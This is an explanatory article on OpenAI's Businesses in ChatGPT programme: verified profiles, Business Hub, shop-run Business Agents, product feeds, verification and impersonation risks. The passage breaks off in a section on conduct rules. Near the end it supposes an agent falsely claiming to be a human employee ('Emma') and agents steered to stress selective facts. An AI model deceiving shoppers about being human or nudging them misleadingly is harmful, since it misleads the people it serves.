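# How verified Business Agents answer shoppers in ChatGPT and what they share with businesses

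## What OpenAI launched for businesses in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI launched a beta of Businesses in ChatGPT, a programme that lets companies manage how they appear in ChatGPT and answer customers there. A company first claims a page about itself, which becomes a verified profile once OpenAI has confirmed who manages it. The company runs that page from a portal called Business Hub. A company that qualifies can also publish a Business Agent, an AI chat assistant that answers shoppers on behalf of that company only.

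OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, promoted the programme to companies by pointing to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure is OpenAI's own and counts people who use the chatbot for any purpose, so the audience for a shop's profile is surely far smaller. Profiles are open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT is available, but agents are open only to eligible e-commerce and online-service businesses in the United States.

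Business Hub and Business Agents are both free at launch, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*, a summary for the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. That doesn't rule out OpenAI charging for them later, and businesses that want to advertise their agents have to pay from the start. OpenAI told businesses that it plans to add countries, business categories and tools for larger organisations.

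### Language models, agents and product feeds

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Engineers train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to correct its predictions. The trained model can explain things, compare them and hold a conversation, but its training stops at some date and it doesn't contain any shop's current stock list. If a shopper asks for the price of a particular tent and the model has no other source of information, it may well produce a price that only looks likely. To give the right price, it needs access to that price when it answers, either from a web page or from data supplied by the shop.

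An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone, often using tools such as web search or a payment system. Companies use the term loosely, for everything from help-desk chatbots to software that works unattended for hours. Shoppers most need to know whom an agent acts for. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), which announced an earlier shopping feature, described ChatGPT as the user's AI agent and compared it to a personal shopper. A Business Agent instead represents the shop and answers from information and guidelines that the shop provides.

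A product feed is a structured file, or a live connection, that lists a shop's products with their prices and availability. An entry for a rucksack might give its name, capacity, price, a link to its page and whether it is in stock. The feed gives software these facts in a fixed format, so the software doesn't have to extract them from a web page. When OpenAI first brought purchases into the chat, Fortune (2025) reported that merchants who want ChatGPT to recommend their goods have to supply this kind of structured, detailed data.

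Southern (2026) reported in September, in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, that ChatGPT's shopping results were drawing more of their product picks from sources connected by feed, and that the visibility of individual stores had also shifted. This gives shops a reason to care about Business Hub, where a verified business can add a feed without building an agent.

### The parts of the programme and the names around it

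Several of the names sound alike, and some of them belong to products that have nothing to do with shoppers.

| Name | What it is | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own answer | The ordinary response, which may mention a business | Anyone who asks ChatGPT a question |
| Verified profile | A company's page in ChatGPT, with a blue check | Shoppers read it; the company edits it |
| Business Agent | A chat assistant that answers for one business | Shoppers, in a separate, labelled chat |
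| Business Hub | The portal for profile details, feeds, agents and usage figures | The company |
| ChatGPT Ads | Paid placements inside ChatGPT | Advertisers buy them; users see them |
| ChatGPT Business | A workplace subscription to ChatGPT | A company's own staff |
| Workspace agents | Shared agents for a team's internal work | A company's own staff |

The most important distinction for a shopper is between ChatGPT's own answers and the Business Agent's replies. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a good beginner's tent and the answer names an outdoor shop. OpenAI's system, not the shop, chose the words of that answer. The shopper can then open the shop's profile and, if the shop has published an agent, start a conversation with it. The replies in that conversation come from an assistant that represents the seller. OpenAI labels the agent chat and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers,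 according to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web.

The profile lists a company's website, description, products and services, much as a business directory would. Lacsina's *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles* compares it with the business profiles in Google Search and Maps, which companies also claim and keep up to date. The comparison is fair for the page itself. The chat assistant that speaks for the company is a larger addition, but it is less widely available because it is so far limited to certain American businesses.

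Controlling its profile gives a company only partial influence over ChatGPT's own answers. Rijo (2026) compared two OpenAI passages in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*, an article for PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising. In the announcement, OpenAI said feeds help people explore products with "the most accurate and up-to-date details". On the sign-up page, it wrote only that ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions". A shop that uploads today's prices therefore makes them available to ChatGPT, but they are not guaranteed to appear in any given answer.

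Business Hub also shows a company aggregate figures, such as how often ChatGPT mentions it and how many people click through to its website. OpenAI says it does not share users' chats with businesses.

ChatGPT Ads is a separate business that OpenAI has been building since February 2026. Its one link to the new programme is that a company can make its Business Agent the destination of an ad, so that a user who clicks the ad starts a conversation with the agent. OpenAI had been testing this format since September under the name Sponsored Agents. Constantin put advertising sales at a pace of more than $1 billion a year in August, and the number of advertisers at 100,000 by November. Free profiles and agents give many more companies something to advertise, which probably partly explains why OpenAI charges nothing for them.

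ChatGPT Business, despite its similar name, is for a firm's staff rather than its shoppers. OpenAI sells it as a secure workspace that brings together a firm's team members, business knowledge and apps. Workspace agents are also for staff. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), published in April, describes them as shared agents that prepare reports, write code and move long-running tasks forward, within permissions that the organisation sets. A retailer might pay for ChatGPT Business so that its purchasing team can draft reports, and separately run a Business Agent for its customers.

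Four days before the launch, Rijo (2026) warned in *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* that the new programme could be confused with the ChatGPT Business subscription. The Indian news site ummid.com confused the two on 11 November. Its article, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Business* (2026), used the subscription's name for the programme throughout. It also gave the launch date as 11 November, a day later than the date on OpenAI's announcement.

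### From checkout to finding a shop

Before this programme, OpenAI had tried letting shoppers pay inside ChatGPT. On 29 September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would follow soon. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users.

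When a user asked a shopping question, for instance about running shoes under $100, ChatGPT listed products from across the web. If a product supported the feature, the user could tap a "Buy" button and confirm the order, delivery address and payment method. ChatGPT then sent the details to the merchant's system through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order and, if it accepted, took payment through its usual provider and shipped the goods. At first the feature handled one item at a time. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale.

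OpenAI said that the fee did not affect product results and that it did not prefer Instant Checkout items. In the same announcement, it said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account whether Instant Checkout was enabled, along with availability, price, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. A shop's participation could therefore affect where it ranked among sellers of the same product.

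At an investor conference on 3 March 2026, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said that only around a dozen of the platform's merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT and Google's and Microsoft's assistants. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* repeated that figure and a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. The claim about users comes from one unnamed person familiar with the project.

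Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports Walmart executive Daniel Danker as saying that purchases completed inside ChatGPT had a conversion rate three times lower than those where the user went on to Walmart's website. A conversion rate is the share of interested shoppers who end up buying. This fits the report about users who looked and did not buy, but it is one retailer's experience, and a retailer has its own reasons to want customers on its own site.

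Running a checkout also turned out to involve much more than taking payment. Finkelstein said it has to handle things such as subscriptions, inventory, shipping, taxes and merchandising options. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, interpreted OpenAI's change of course as an acknowledgement that merchants' own apps might handle these details better. A spokesperson told the publication that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", the programs that companies such as Target and Instacart build to run within ChatGPT, and that OpenAI was prioritizing search and product discovery.

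OpenAI itself explained the change on 24 March 2026 in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that Instant Checkout had at first been less flexible than the company wanted. Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people decide what to buy. The company gave no sales figures and did not mention the weak demand that others had reported. Instant Checkout was over within six months as the general way of buying things in ChatGPT, but TechInformed pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation still listed it as available to approved partners.

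Much of what Business Hub now offers grew out of that March update. OpenAI added visual browsing and side-by-side comparison of products by price, reviews and features. It also extended the Agentic Commerce Protocol to carry product feeds and promotions as well as orders. Seven leading retailers, including Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot, had already connected to the protocol for this purpose, and Shopify's merchants were included automatically through its catalogue. Mid-sized shops outside Shopify found it harder to connect. November's self-service feeds are meant for such businesses, and the agents let a company talk with shoppers in ChatGPT without developing an app.

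On 6 November Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the e-commerce research firm Marketplace Pulse, described an unfinished ChatGPT feature named Business Hub, which he had followed in early form since August. A banner had appeared that day inviting companies to claim their business in ChatGPT. It offered a count of mentions, a way to keep products and details current, and an agent that would answer customers from context the business controls. Rijo stressed that the account then rested entirely on one person's view of an interface OpenAI had not announced. OpenAI's launch on 10 November confirmed the core of Kaziukėnas's account.

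Payment inside ChatGPT returned almost immediately, as a tool for shoppers. On 13 November, OpenAI announced a wallet that lets a user's own agent pay at ordinary websites, with the user's approval and without access to the actual card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It went first to US Pro subscribers, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The wallet is separate from Businesses in ChatGPT, and shoppers who decide to buy after talking to a Business Agent still do so on the brand's own website.

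The agents reached people gradually. On 16 November, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* that he did not yet have access to the tool for building one, but that others were starting to see the feature in ChatGPT and Business Hub. His example was the agent of Chewy, an American pet-supplies retailer.

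## How a business is verified and which ones may have an agent

A company has to claim its profile before it can get a blue check or publish an agent. ChatGPT often already has a profile of the business, drawn from public listings. Claiming the profile puts someone from the business in charge of it.

That person must own the business or have authority to represent it, according to the FAQ on OpenAI's sign-up page, which Rijo quotes. Charities can also claim and verify a profile, according to Nonprofit Tech for Good's *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (2026).

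### Claiming a profile, step by step

To claim a business, the owner signs in to ChatGPT, opens Business Hub, searches for the business and selects its listing. *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026) notes that the claim stays with the ChatGPT account that made it. *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile* (Stone, 2026) therefore recommends using a work account that the company controls. A shop that used an employee's personal account could have trouble managing its profile after that employee left.

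If ChatGPT has no listing for an online business, the owner can add one. The owner then has to show a connection to the business by one of four methods. Business Hub offers only the methods that apply to that business.

| Method | What the owner does | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Business phone | Enters a code that arrives by text or automated call | The person can answer the business's phone |
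| Business email | Enters a code that arrives by email | The person can read the business's email |
| Website domain | Adds a line of text to the domain's settings | The person controls the website's address |
| Shopify | Connects the shop's Shopify account | The person has access to the shop's account |

Stone advises that phone and email are the quickest methods if the business's public listing already shows the right number or address. The website method is more technical. ChatGPT supplies a short piece of text, and the owner adds it to the domain's settings in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for finding the computers behind a web address. This shows that the owner has access to those settings.

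This step can fail for an honest owner. Many settings pages add the domain name automatically, so if the owner types the full address, the entry contains the domain twice and the check fails. Even a correct entry can take time to appear, so Stone suggests checking again later rather than adding a second record.

After the owner submits the claim, OpenAI reviews it and emails its decision. Persona, an outside company, then runs an identity check for OpenAI. It may ask for a government-issued ID, business registration details or proof that the person can act for the business, according to the OpenAI help article quoted in *Should we claim ChatGPT Business Hub for our local clients* (2026). This guide for marketing agencies is by RecoRadar, which audits how often AI assistants name particular businesses.

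In a forum post of 17 November quoted by RecoRadar, Elizabeth Rule of Sterling Sky, an agency that was helping clients through the process, said the requirements included a video showing the person's face, a government ID such as a passport, and a government business number such as an EIN, the US tax number for employers. She said the agency couldn't complete the check on a client's behalf.

Accounts differ on whether every business has to pass the identity check. Komando wrote on 17 November that the blue check requires a government ID, and that passing the identity check unlocks editing, usage figures and product uploads. Stone also described the check as a fixed step. The help article was less definite on 3 December, stating that a feature "may still ask" for verification with Persona after a business verifies its website or connects Shopify. OpenAI may have relaxed the process, or the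 process may always have depended on which verification route a business used. A business that wants the blue check will probably still have to show ID, since the newer wording does not offer the badge without it.

Owners should get the details right before they finish, because a new profile created through Persona is published automatically when OpenAI approves it, and owners can delete only unpublished drafts. According to the help article, they should enter the legal name on their registration documents and put any trading name in a separate field.

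Once OpenAI has approved the business, the owner can add colleagues or an outside agency as administrators, using the email address of each administrator's ChatGPT account. The agency can then help run the profile without having made the claim itself.

### Routes for Shopify merchants and existing customers

Shopify merchants can connect their shop from either Business Hub or the shop's control panel. OpenAI said this would "streamline verification". According to Rijo, the merchant connects the shop, reviews the product details, prices and availability that arrive automatically from Shopify's catalogue, then previews and publishes the agent.

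Connecting through Shopify is faster, but the December help article lists it among the cases where a business may still need an identity check through Persona. Connecting a shop outside the United States doesn't make it eligible for an agent.

Shopify has its own interest in promoting this route. Rijo reported that the company told investors on 3 November that orders from AI searches had risen to 3.3 times their level a year earlier. Shopify did not disclose the starting number, so the increase could be a small share of its merchants' sales.

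Businesses that already advertise with OpenAI, or buy its Enterprise service for large organisations, can claim their profile through their OpenAI representative. Dealing with a person should help a company with many brands or a complicated ownership structure. OpenAI doesn't promise to exempt these businesses from the checks.

### Which businesses qualify

Many companies that can claim a profile can't have an agent, because OpenAI limits agents to American e-commerce and online-service businesses.

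| Business | Can it claim a profile? | Can it have an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| American online pet shop | Yes, if eligible | Yes, if eligible and the builder has reached it |
| German online clothes shop | Yes, if eligible | No, because it is outside the US |
| Chicago restaurant with a ChatGPT listing | Yes, if eligible | Not as a restaurant |
| New Chicago café with no listing | Generally not yet | Not as a café |

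OpenAI has a good deal of discretion over which businesses are eligible. According to the FAQ, eligibility depends on factors including industry, location and OpenAI's "verification and integrity checks", so a business doesn't qualify just by being in a country where ChatGPT works. Stone's guide assumes that cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets can claim profiles, for example, but OpenAI could still reject one because of its industry or location.

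Businesses with physical premises have had particular difficulty. The day after the launch, Makhana Mornings' *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026), written for Indian readers, reported that local stores and restaurants could claim only an existing US listing. This excluded a restaurant in Mumbai, even though ChatGPT is available in India. A week later, Komando reported that some shops with a physical location were being put on a waiting list.

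OpenAI has since relaxed the rule for some businesses outside the United States. By 1 December, its help article said that "some listings" there could be claimed using the business's phone number or website domain. Adding a new local listing was still "generally unavailable", so a café that ChatGPT didn't already list might have nothing to claim. A company with several branches has to claim each one separately, because claiming the main brand doesn't cover them.

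OpenAI's Business Agents policy lists the categories eligible for agents, and a separate Businesses in ChatGPT policy covers the whole programme. The launch announcement describes eligible businesses only broadly, as e-commerce and online services, so a company in a regulated or sensitive trade should check both policies before it starts.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in May 2026, probably also restrict what shops can list. They bar sellers from offering pornography, gambling and certain other things through OpenAI's commerce features. The rules cover product feeds, merchants and the web pages they link to, and OpenAI reserves the right to remove a product or seller for any reason. They predate Business Agents, so they don't list which businesses may have one. But a shop that uploads a feed of banned goods would apparently break them whether or not it has an agent.

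### The gradual release of agents

A business that met the conditions for an agent could not always build one immediately. In mid-November, Schwartz could not get into the agent builder. A notice said that OpenAI was "gradually rolling out this feature to different types of businesses" and that his would have it "soon", without giving a date.

Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist, had already posted a screenshot of the builder. Kaziukėnas, who had spotted Business Hub before the launch, posted a video of himself using Chewy's agent, which he reached through a "Start chat" button. Schwartz typed the same query but could not reproduce the result. Shoppers' access seems to have been as uneven as businesses', so a company that published an agent in those first days couldn't assume every customer would see it.

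The notice is also a poor guide to whether a business qualifies. Stone expected most local trades to see it, although OpenAI did not choose local trades for the launch. A plumber who reads "soon" might have to wait for OpenAI to extend the programme to plumbers, rather than just wait for a turn.

The December change for foreign listings widened access only to profiles. Nonprofit Tech for Good wrote on 24 November that verified nonprofits can "easily create Business Agents", which is broader than OpenAI's launch terms. An American charity with an online shop might well qualify, but the article is weak evidence that OpenAI has opened agents to charities in general. A charity should check its eligibility in Business Hub before planning around an agent.

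### What the blue check certifies

When Kaziukėnas hovered over the blue check on Chewy's profile, he saw the text "OpenAI verified that this profile is managed by an owner or authorized representative." The badge is useful evidence that a profile belongs to the business it names.

The claim process checks phone numbers, domains, identity documents and business registrations, which are weak evidence of the quality of what a company sells. A verified business with a proper registration and a genuine owner can still sell tents that leak or treat its customers badly.

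The badge also doesn't guarantee accurate prices or useful answers. OpenAI's rules make businesses responsible for keeping their agents' prices accurate, but the badge doesn't mean that OpenAI has checked each price. Chewy was verified, but when Kaziukėnas asked its agent for dog toys, the agent replied that it had no live Chewy product catalogue connected.

A shopper can reasonably count a blue check in a profile's favour, but a missing one doesn't show that a business is fake. Many genuine businesses haven't claimed their profiles, and some local ones can't yet do so.

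Verification doesn't get a business recommended more often. According to OpenAI's help article, claiming a profile "doesn't change its visibility in ChatGPT". Komando adds that ChatGPT still draws on reviews and other websites, so an old directory entry with the wrong address can still cause problems after the owner corrects the profile.

### Impersonation

Someone who took over a shop's profile could change its contact details or send customers to a fake website. With an agent, an impostor could also answer customers' questions in the shop's name. OpenAI's checks make this harder. The code, domain or Shopify check requires access to something that belongs to the business, so a stranger who knows only a shop's name and address should fail it. The identity check requires a real person to show documents. An employee who can answer the shop's phone might pass the first check, but would then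 have to use their own face and ID, and might have to prove their authority.

Copycat businesses are a harder problem. If a fraudster registered a web address one letter away from a well-known shop's and added it to ChatGPT as a new business, the domain check would succeed because the fraudster controls that address. A registered company with a similar name might even supply genuine documents. OpenAI would then have to notice during its own review that the business was trading on someone else's name. If some website claims now go through without Persona, as the December wording suggests, that review matters even more for those profiles.

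The blue check may well help shoppers, but only those who open the business's profile. Because claiming a profile doesn't affect visibility, a genuine company can't rely on the check to push a copycat out of ChatGPT's own answers. Stone, however, argues that when there are many copycat names, a verified profile is the clearest way to tell ChatGPT which company is the real one.

The help article also mentions "disputing ownership" of a profile, so a company can apparently challenge someone else's claim to its page. Owners can reduce the risk of someone else taking over their profile by claiming it early and keeping control of the account they use. OpenAI also tells them to keep personal claim invitations private.

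Two days after the launch, Stone warned that business owners should expect fake emails that say their listing is at risk, ask them to verify again through a link, or offer a top position in ChatGPT for a fee. This was a prediction, not a report of actual cases, but it is sensible because owners now expect OpenAI to email them about their claims and ask for identity documents. A convincing fake could therefore collect a passport photo as well as a password. Stone advises typing ChatGPT's address into the browser and opening Business Hub from there, instead of following a link in a message.

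## How a Business Agent answers a shopper, step by step

For a business with access, the agent builder drafts a setup from material on the company's website, which someone at the company can then correct and extend. Lily Ray, whose screenshot of the builder Schwartz published, called the setup process "pretty low-effort" because so many of the recommendations came from the site. She was not describing the quality of the finished agent's answers.

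### Building and testing the agent

OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*, the programme's sign-up page, describes an agent that answers "with your product and policy information, using guidelines you control". For a shoe shop, this would include product information such as prices and sizes in stock, and policy information such as delivery charges and how long customers have to return something.

Guidelines are instructions for how the agent should use these facts. The shoe shop might tell its agent to ask what surface a customer runs on before suggesting a pair, or to send questions about a damaged order to the shop's staff. Guidelines can't make up for missing facts, so an instruction to give every customer a delivery date won't help if the shop hasn't supplied any delivery times.

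The automatic draft saves work, but it can repeat the website's mistakes. Many shops have an old returns page they forgot to delete, or a help article that mentions a discontinued service. A shopper might notice the date on the page and ignore it, but if the builder copies the old rule into the agent's setup, the agent could present it to customers as current. Someone who knows the business should read the whole draft, particularly the parts about money and deadlines.

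Rijo reported that businesses can test an agent before they publish it. The most useful test questions are those the shop's staff can already answer. Staff might ask for a size that sold out yesterday, or whether a customer can return shoes after running in them. They should also ask for something the shop has never sold, because an agent that invents a product in a test may well do the same with a customer.

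### Where the answers come from

An agent's language model needs the shop's current information each time a customer asks a question. Engineers commonly provide this information through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds what is relevant and gives it to the model along with the question.

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I send these back if I've run in them?" The software searches the shop's documents for passages about returns. This search often matches meaning as well as exact words, so it can find a rule about "used footwear" even though the customer didn't use that phrase. The software then gives the model the passage, along with the question, the earlier messages and the shop's guidelines, and the model uses them to write its reply.

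Prices and stock levels need a slightly different method. A returns policy might change once a year, but the last pair in a popular size can sell at any moment. For a question about stock, the software can look up the product in the shop's feed and pass its current price and availability to the model, which then only has to put them into a sentence.

Both methods reduce guessing, but neither guarantees a correct answer. The search might find the rule for sale items when the customer asked about a full-price pair. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model might overlook an exception in it.

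OpenAI has described what information an agent uses, but it doesn't appear to have published which model runs the agents, exactly how the system finds information for them, or which source an agent follows when a shop's feed and website disagree. The steps above are the usual way to build such an assistant, and OpenAI's version may differ.

*Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's documentation for developers, recommends that a shop upload its entire feed as a file once a day, then send changes throughout the day through an API. An API lets two computer systems exchange data automatically. A shop with a small catalogue can send everything through the API.

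The documentation also tells shops to give each version of a product its own entry. A running shoe in size 10 wide should have a different identifier from the same shoe in size 10 standard, and its own price, availability and web link where those differ. Otherwise, the feed might list the shoe as available when only the standard width is left. OpenAI says that adding optional details, such as links to a shop's policies, can improve answers.

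These instructions date from July 2026, before Business Agents existed, when only approved partners could supply feeds. The self-service uploads in Business Hub may work differently. Shops still need to send accurate entries and replace them when something changes.

### From a question to a chat with the shop

A shopper usually starts by asking ChatGPT itself for a product, such as road-running shoes under $140 that suit wide feet. ChatGPT writes its own answer and names a few shops. The shopper can then open a shop's profile, which shows a "Start chat" button only if the business has created an agent.

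When the shopper presses the button, the agent chat opens with a label showing that she is no longer reading ChatGPT's own answer and a notice that the business can't see her chats. She can then ask about sizes, delivery or returns, and the agent answers from the shop's information.

| Step | What the shopper does | Who or what answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks ChatGPT for running shoes | ChatGPT |
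| 2 | Opens the profile of a shop in the answer | Nobody; the profile lists the shop's details |
| 3 | Presses "Start chat" and asks about sizes | The shop's Business Agent |
| 4 | Asks a follow-up question about returns | The shop's Business Agent |
| 5 | Follows a link to buy the shoes | The shop's own website |

Follow-up questions can be short because a chat assistant normally receives the earlier messages in the same conversation. If she has just asked about a particular shoe, "Does it come in blue?" should be enough. But the agent chat is a separate conversation, and the agent may not have the details she gave ChatGPT, so she would be wise to repeat her size, budget and deadline when she first enters it.

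Some people will take a shorter route and reach an agent by clicking one of the ads that OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced.

ChatGPT finishes its own answer, including any part that mentions the shop, before the shopper opens the agent chat, so the shop's agent doesn't write any of it. A shop's feed can supply facts for that answer, but under the merchant feed terms that OpenAI (2026) published in June, OpenAI doesn't have to use or show anything a merchant submits.

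When ChatGPT writes that a shoe is good for wide feet, it may have drawn on reviews, several websites and the seller's own description. The shop's agent may be right if it writes the same thing, and may have better information about the shop's stock, but it isn't an independent reviewer.

### Comparing shoes from two shops

Comparing two rival shops shows where an agent does and doesn't help. For example, ChatGPT might suggest one pair of shoes from each of two fictional shops, Fellside and Harbour, which both have agents. The shopper wants to train for a half marathon and worries that new shoes might rub after a few miles.

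ChatGPT can compare the two pairs because its own answer can draw on information from many sellers. The comparison might cover cushioning, weight, reviews and price. Fellside's shoes cost $125 and Harbour's cost $115, so at this point Harbour's pair looks $10 cheaper.

The shopper then opens each shop's agent and asks, in the same words each time, whether the shop has her size in a wide fitting, what delivery costs, and whether she can return the shoes after running in them.

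Both agents reply that her size is in stock. Fellside's agent adds that delivery is free, but that the shop takes back only unworn shoes. Harbour's agent quotes $12 for delivery. Harbour takes back worn shoes within 60 days, but it keeps the delivery charge and deducts another $8 from the refund.

| | Fellside | Harbour | Where the shopper gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the shoes | $125 | $115 | ChatGPT's own answer |
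| Delivery | Free | $12 | Each shop's agent |
| Total to pay | $125 | $127 | Her own addition |
| Return after a run | No | Yes, for $8 | Each shop's agent |
| Cost if the shoes rub | $125 | $20 | Her own calculation |

Including delivery, Fellside is $2 cheaper. But if the shoes rub, she can't return the $125 pair to Fellside, whereas Harbour would refund all but $20 of what she paid. She should probably pay the extra $2 for Harbour, though someone who has worn the same model for years might reasonably choose Fellside.

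Neither agent can reliably make that comparison. Fellside's agent answers from Fellside's information, so it has no dependable source for Harbour's returns policy, and she should ask Harbour about that. If she asks Fellside's agent anyway, it might decline, or it might answer from the model's general training, which could be years old.

Each shop also chooses what its agent emphasises. Fellside could write guidelines telling its agent to mention free delivery early and often, and Harbour could do the same with its returns policy. Both claims would be true, but either could distract the shopper from a cost that matters more to her.

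The shopper could copy both agents' replies into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation and ask it to work out the totals. That would save her some arithmetic, but ChatGPT would be relying on the agents' figures, so if Harbour's agent had given the wrong delivery charge, Harbour's total would be wrong too.

She may not need the agents. ChatGPT can search the web, and if both shops publish clear delivery and returns pages, its own answer might already include those details. An agent is most useful when that answer leaves something out, or when a detail changes too quickly for a web page to be reliable.

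The comparison is uneven if only one shop has an agent. A shopper could easily learn many reassuring things about Fellside and nothing more about Harbour because Harbour is based abroad or hasn't reached the builder yet. In that case she should check Harbour's website before choosing Fellside.

### The first public test

The best-known test of a real Business Agent was much less successful. Juozas Kaziukėnas asked Chewy's agent for dog toys, and it declined to suggest any, replying, "I don't have a live Chewy product catalog connected."

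His surprise was reasonable, because Chewy is a large pet retailer that sells plenty of dog toys. A customer who asked the same question in a physical shop would expect staff to show them the shelf.

The agent's reply was unhelpful, but declining was better than making up a list of toys and prices, which could have sent shoppers looking for products that Chewy didn't have.

The agent's explanation isn't proof that no catalogue was connected, because language models can describe their own setup incorrectly. Chewy may have published its agent before adding a product feed, or the feed may have existed but failed to reach the agent. Neither Chewy nor OpenAI appears to have explained publicly what happened.

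Schwartz couldn't reproduce the result, so he could neither confirm the problem nor show that Chewy had fixed it. He asked one agent for one kind of product during a gradual release. His test shows that a verified, well-known retailer's agent can fail at a basic shopping question, but not how often this happens.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published another hands-on test of a named brand's Business Agent, so there is very little evidence of how well the agents work in practice. More tests would help, particularly of shops with a working feed.

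### Missing, stale and wrong data

Chewy's agent seems to have been missing data. A shop can have the same problem on a smaller scale if its feed leaves out some products. For instance, OpenAI's feed rules don't allow prescription-only medicines, so the agent for a pet shop that sells them might have full details of dog beds but nothing about a prescription flea treatment.

In that situation, the agent should reply that it has no information about the treatment, not that the shop doesn't sell it. If an agent tells a shopper that the shop doesn't sell something it probably stocks, the shopper should check the shop's website.

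Stale data is harder to notice, because the agent can give a confident, specific answer. Suppose Harbour uploads its feed at 6 a.m., when it has one pair of the shoes left in size 10 wide. Someone buys that pair at 11 a.m. If Harbour doesn't send an update, its agent could still tell a shopper at 3 p.m. that the shoes are in stock.

The model's answer correctly matches an entry that was true nine hours earlier, and a more capable model would give the same answer. Harbour can fix the problem only by updating its data more often. A daily upload may be enough for a shop that sells thousands of identical socks, but a shop that sells one-of-a-kind vintage jackets needs to update after every sale.

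Discounts can go out of date in the same way. According to OpenAI's July documentation, shops could send promotions only through the API, not in an uploaded file. If Business Hub has the same limit, a small shop that relies on file uploads could run a weekend sale that its agent has no record of. The agent would quote the full price, and some customers might leave without learning about the discount.

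Sometimes the data was wrong from the start. An employee might enter $15 for a $115 pair of shoes, or copy the standard fitting's stock level into the entry for the wide fitting. The agent has no obvious way to recognise the second mistake, because nothing about the entry looks odd.

Under OpenAI's feed terms, merchants are responsible for preventing such errors. A merchant must promise that its information, including prices, "is and will remain complete, correct and current". OpenAI can also ask the merchant to help correct differences between its feed and its website. The terms don't mention Business Agents, but they cover product information that merchants submit for OpenAI to show or recommend to users.

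This promise gives a shop a good reason to be careful, but a typing error can still reach customers until somebody notices it and corrects the entry. Shops could catch many of these errors by asking their own agents about a few products each week and comparing the replies with their websites.

The model can get an answer wrong even with perfect data. Harbour's policy might allow returns of worn shoes but exclude pairs bought in a sale. If the model misses the exception, it could offer a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Putting the exception immediately after the rule in the policy may well help, and staff can repeat the question to see whether the answer improves.

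A shopper usually can't tell whether a false statement that a pair is in stock came from an old feed, a typing error or a mistake by the model. She doesn't need to know the cause, because she can follow the link and check a price, a size or a returns rule on the shop's website before relying on it.

### Buying from the shop

For now, she has to visit that website to buy anything. The feed format lets a shop give the size 10 wide shoe a different web address from the standard fitting, so a link could take her straight to the version she chose. If the shop supplies only a general address for the shoe, she may have to select the size and colour again. She should check her selection either way, since she could easily order the standard fitting instead of the wide one by accident.

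The checkout should also show her the delivery charge, any tax and the final price. If the agent quoted $115 and the website now shows $125, she can still leave without paying. The returns policy might be harder to check at this stage because many shops put it on a separate page. That page is worth opening if the policy affected her choice, as it did with Harbour.

OpenAI is also building agent payments with Visa, according to Constantin. In an agent payment, software completes a purchase for a person who has authorised it, so the person doesn't have to fill in the checkout form. This could eventually remove the last manual step between discussing shoes and ordering them.

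It isn't yet clear how the Visa work will connect with Business Agents. Shoppers might pay inside the Business Agent's chat, or their own AI agent might pay on the shop's website, as OpenAI's wallet already allows for some users. OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a date for purchases inside the chat.

In December 2025, Oliver Jenkyn, Visa's group president for global markets, predicted that 2026 would be the year of AI-assisted shopping. But he thought it might take longer for agents to handle everything from search to purchase.

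## Rules of conduct, sales pressure and responsibility for wrong answers

A shop writes its agent's guidelines, but they must stay within OpenAI's rules. According to Constantin, a Business Agent must say that it is an AI, keep its prices accurate, avoid pressure tactics, and get the user's explicit approval before a purchase or before sharing personal data.

### What the rules forbid in a chat

The AI rule is easiest to apply when a shopper asks directly. If she asks Harbour's agent whether she is talking to a member of staff, the agent would break the rule by answering, "Yes, I'm Emma from the shoe department." An agent that only introduces itself as Emma is a harder case, because some people would assume that Emma is a person who works at the shop. Constantin doesn't specify whether an agent has to say it is an AI at the start of every chat or only when someone asks. OpenAI's label on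 the chat should prevent some confusion, but the shop's name on it doesn't show whether a person is typing.

An agent that quoted $115 for shoes that now cost $125 would apparently break the price rule, even if an old feed caused the error. OpenAI would presumably treat a shop with one late update differently from a shop that quoted low prices every day and charged more at checkout. It is unclear whether a quoted price is accurate if it leaves out a $12 delivery charge that applies to every order. A careful shop would have its agent mention the charge with the price.

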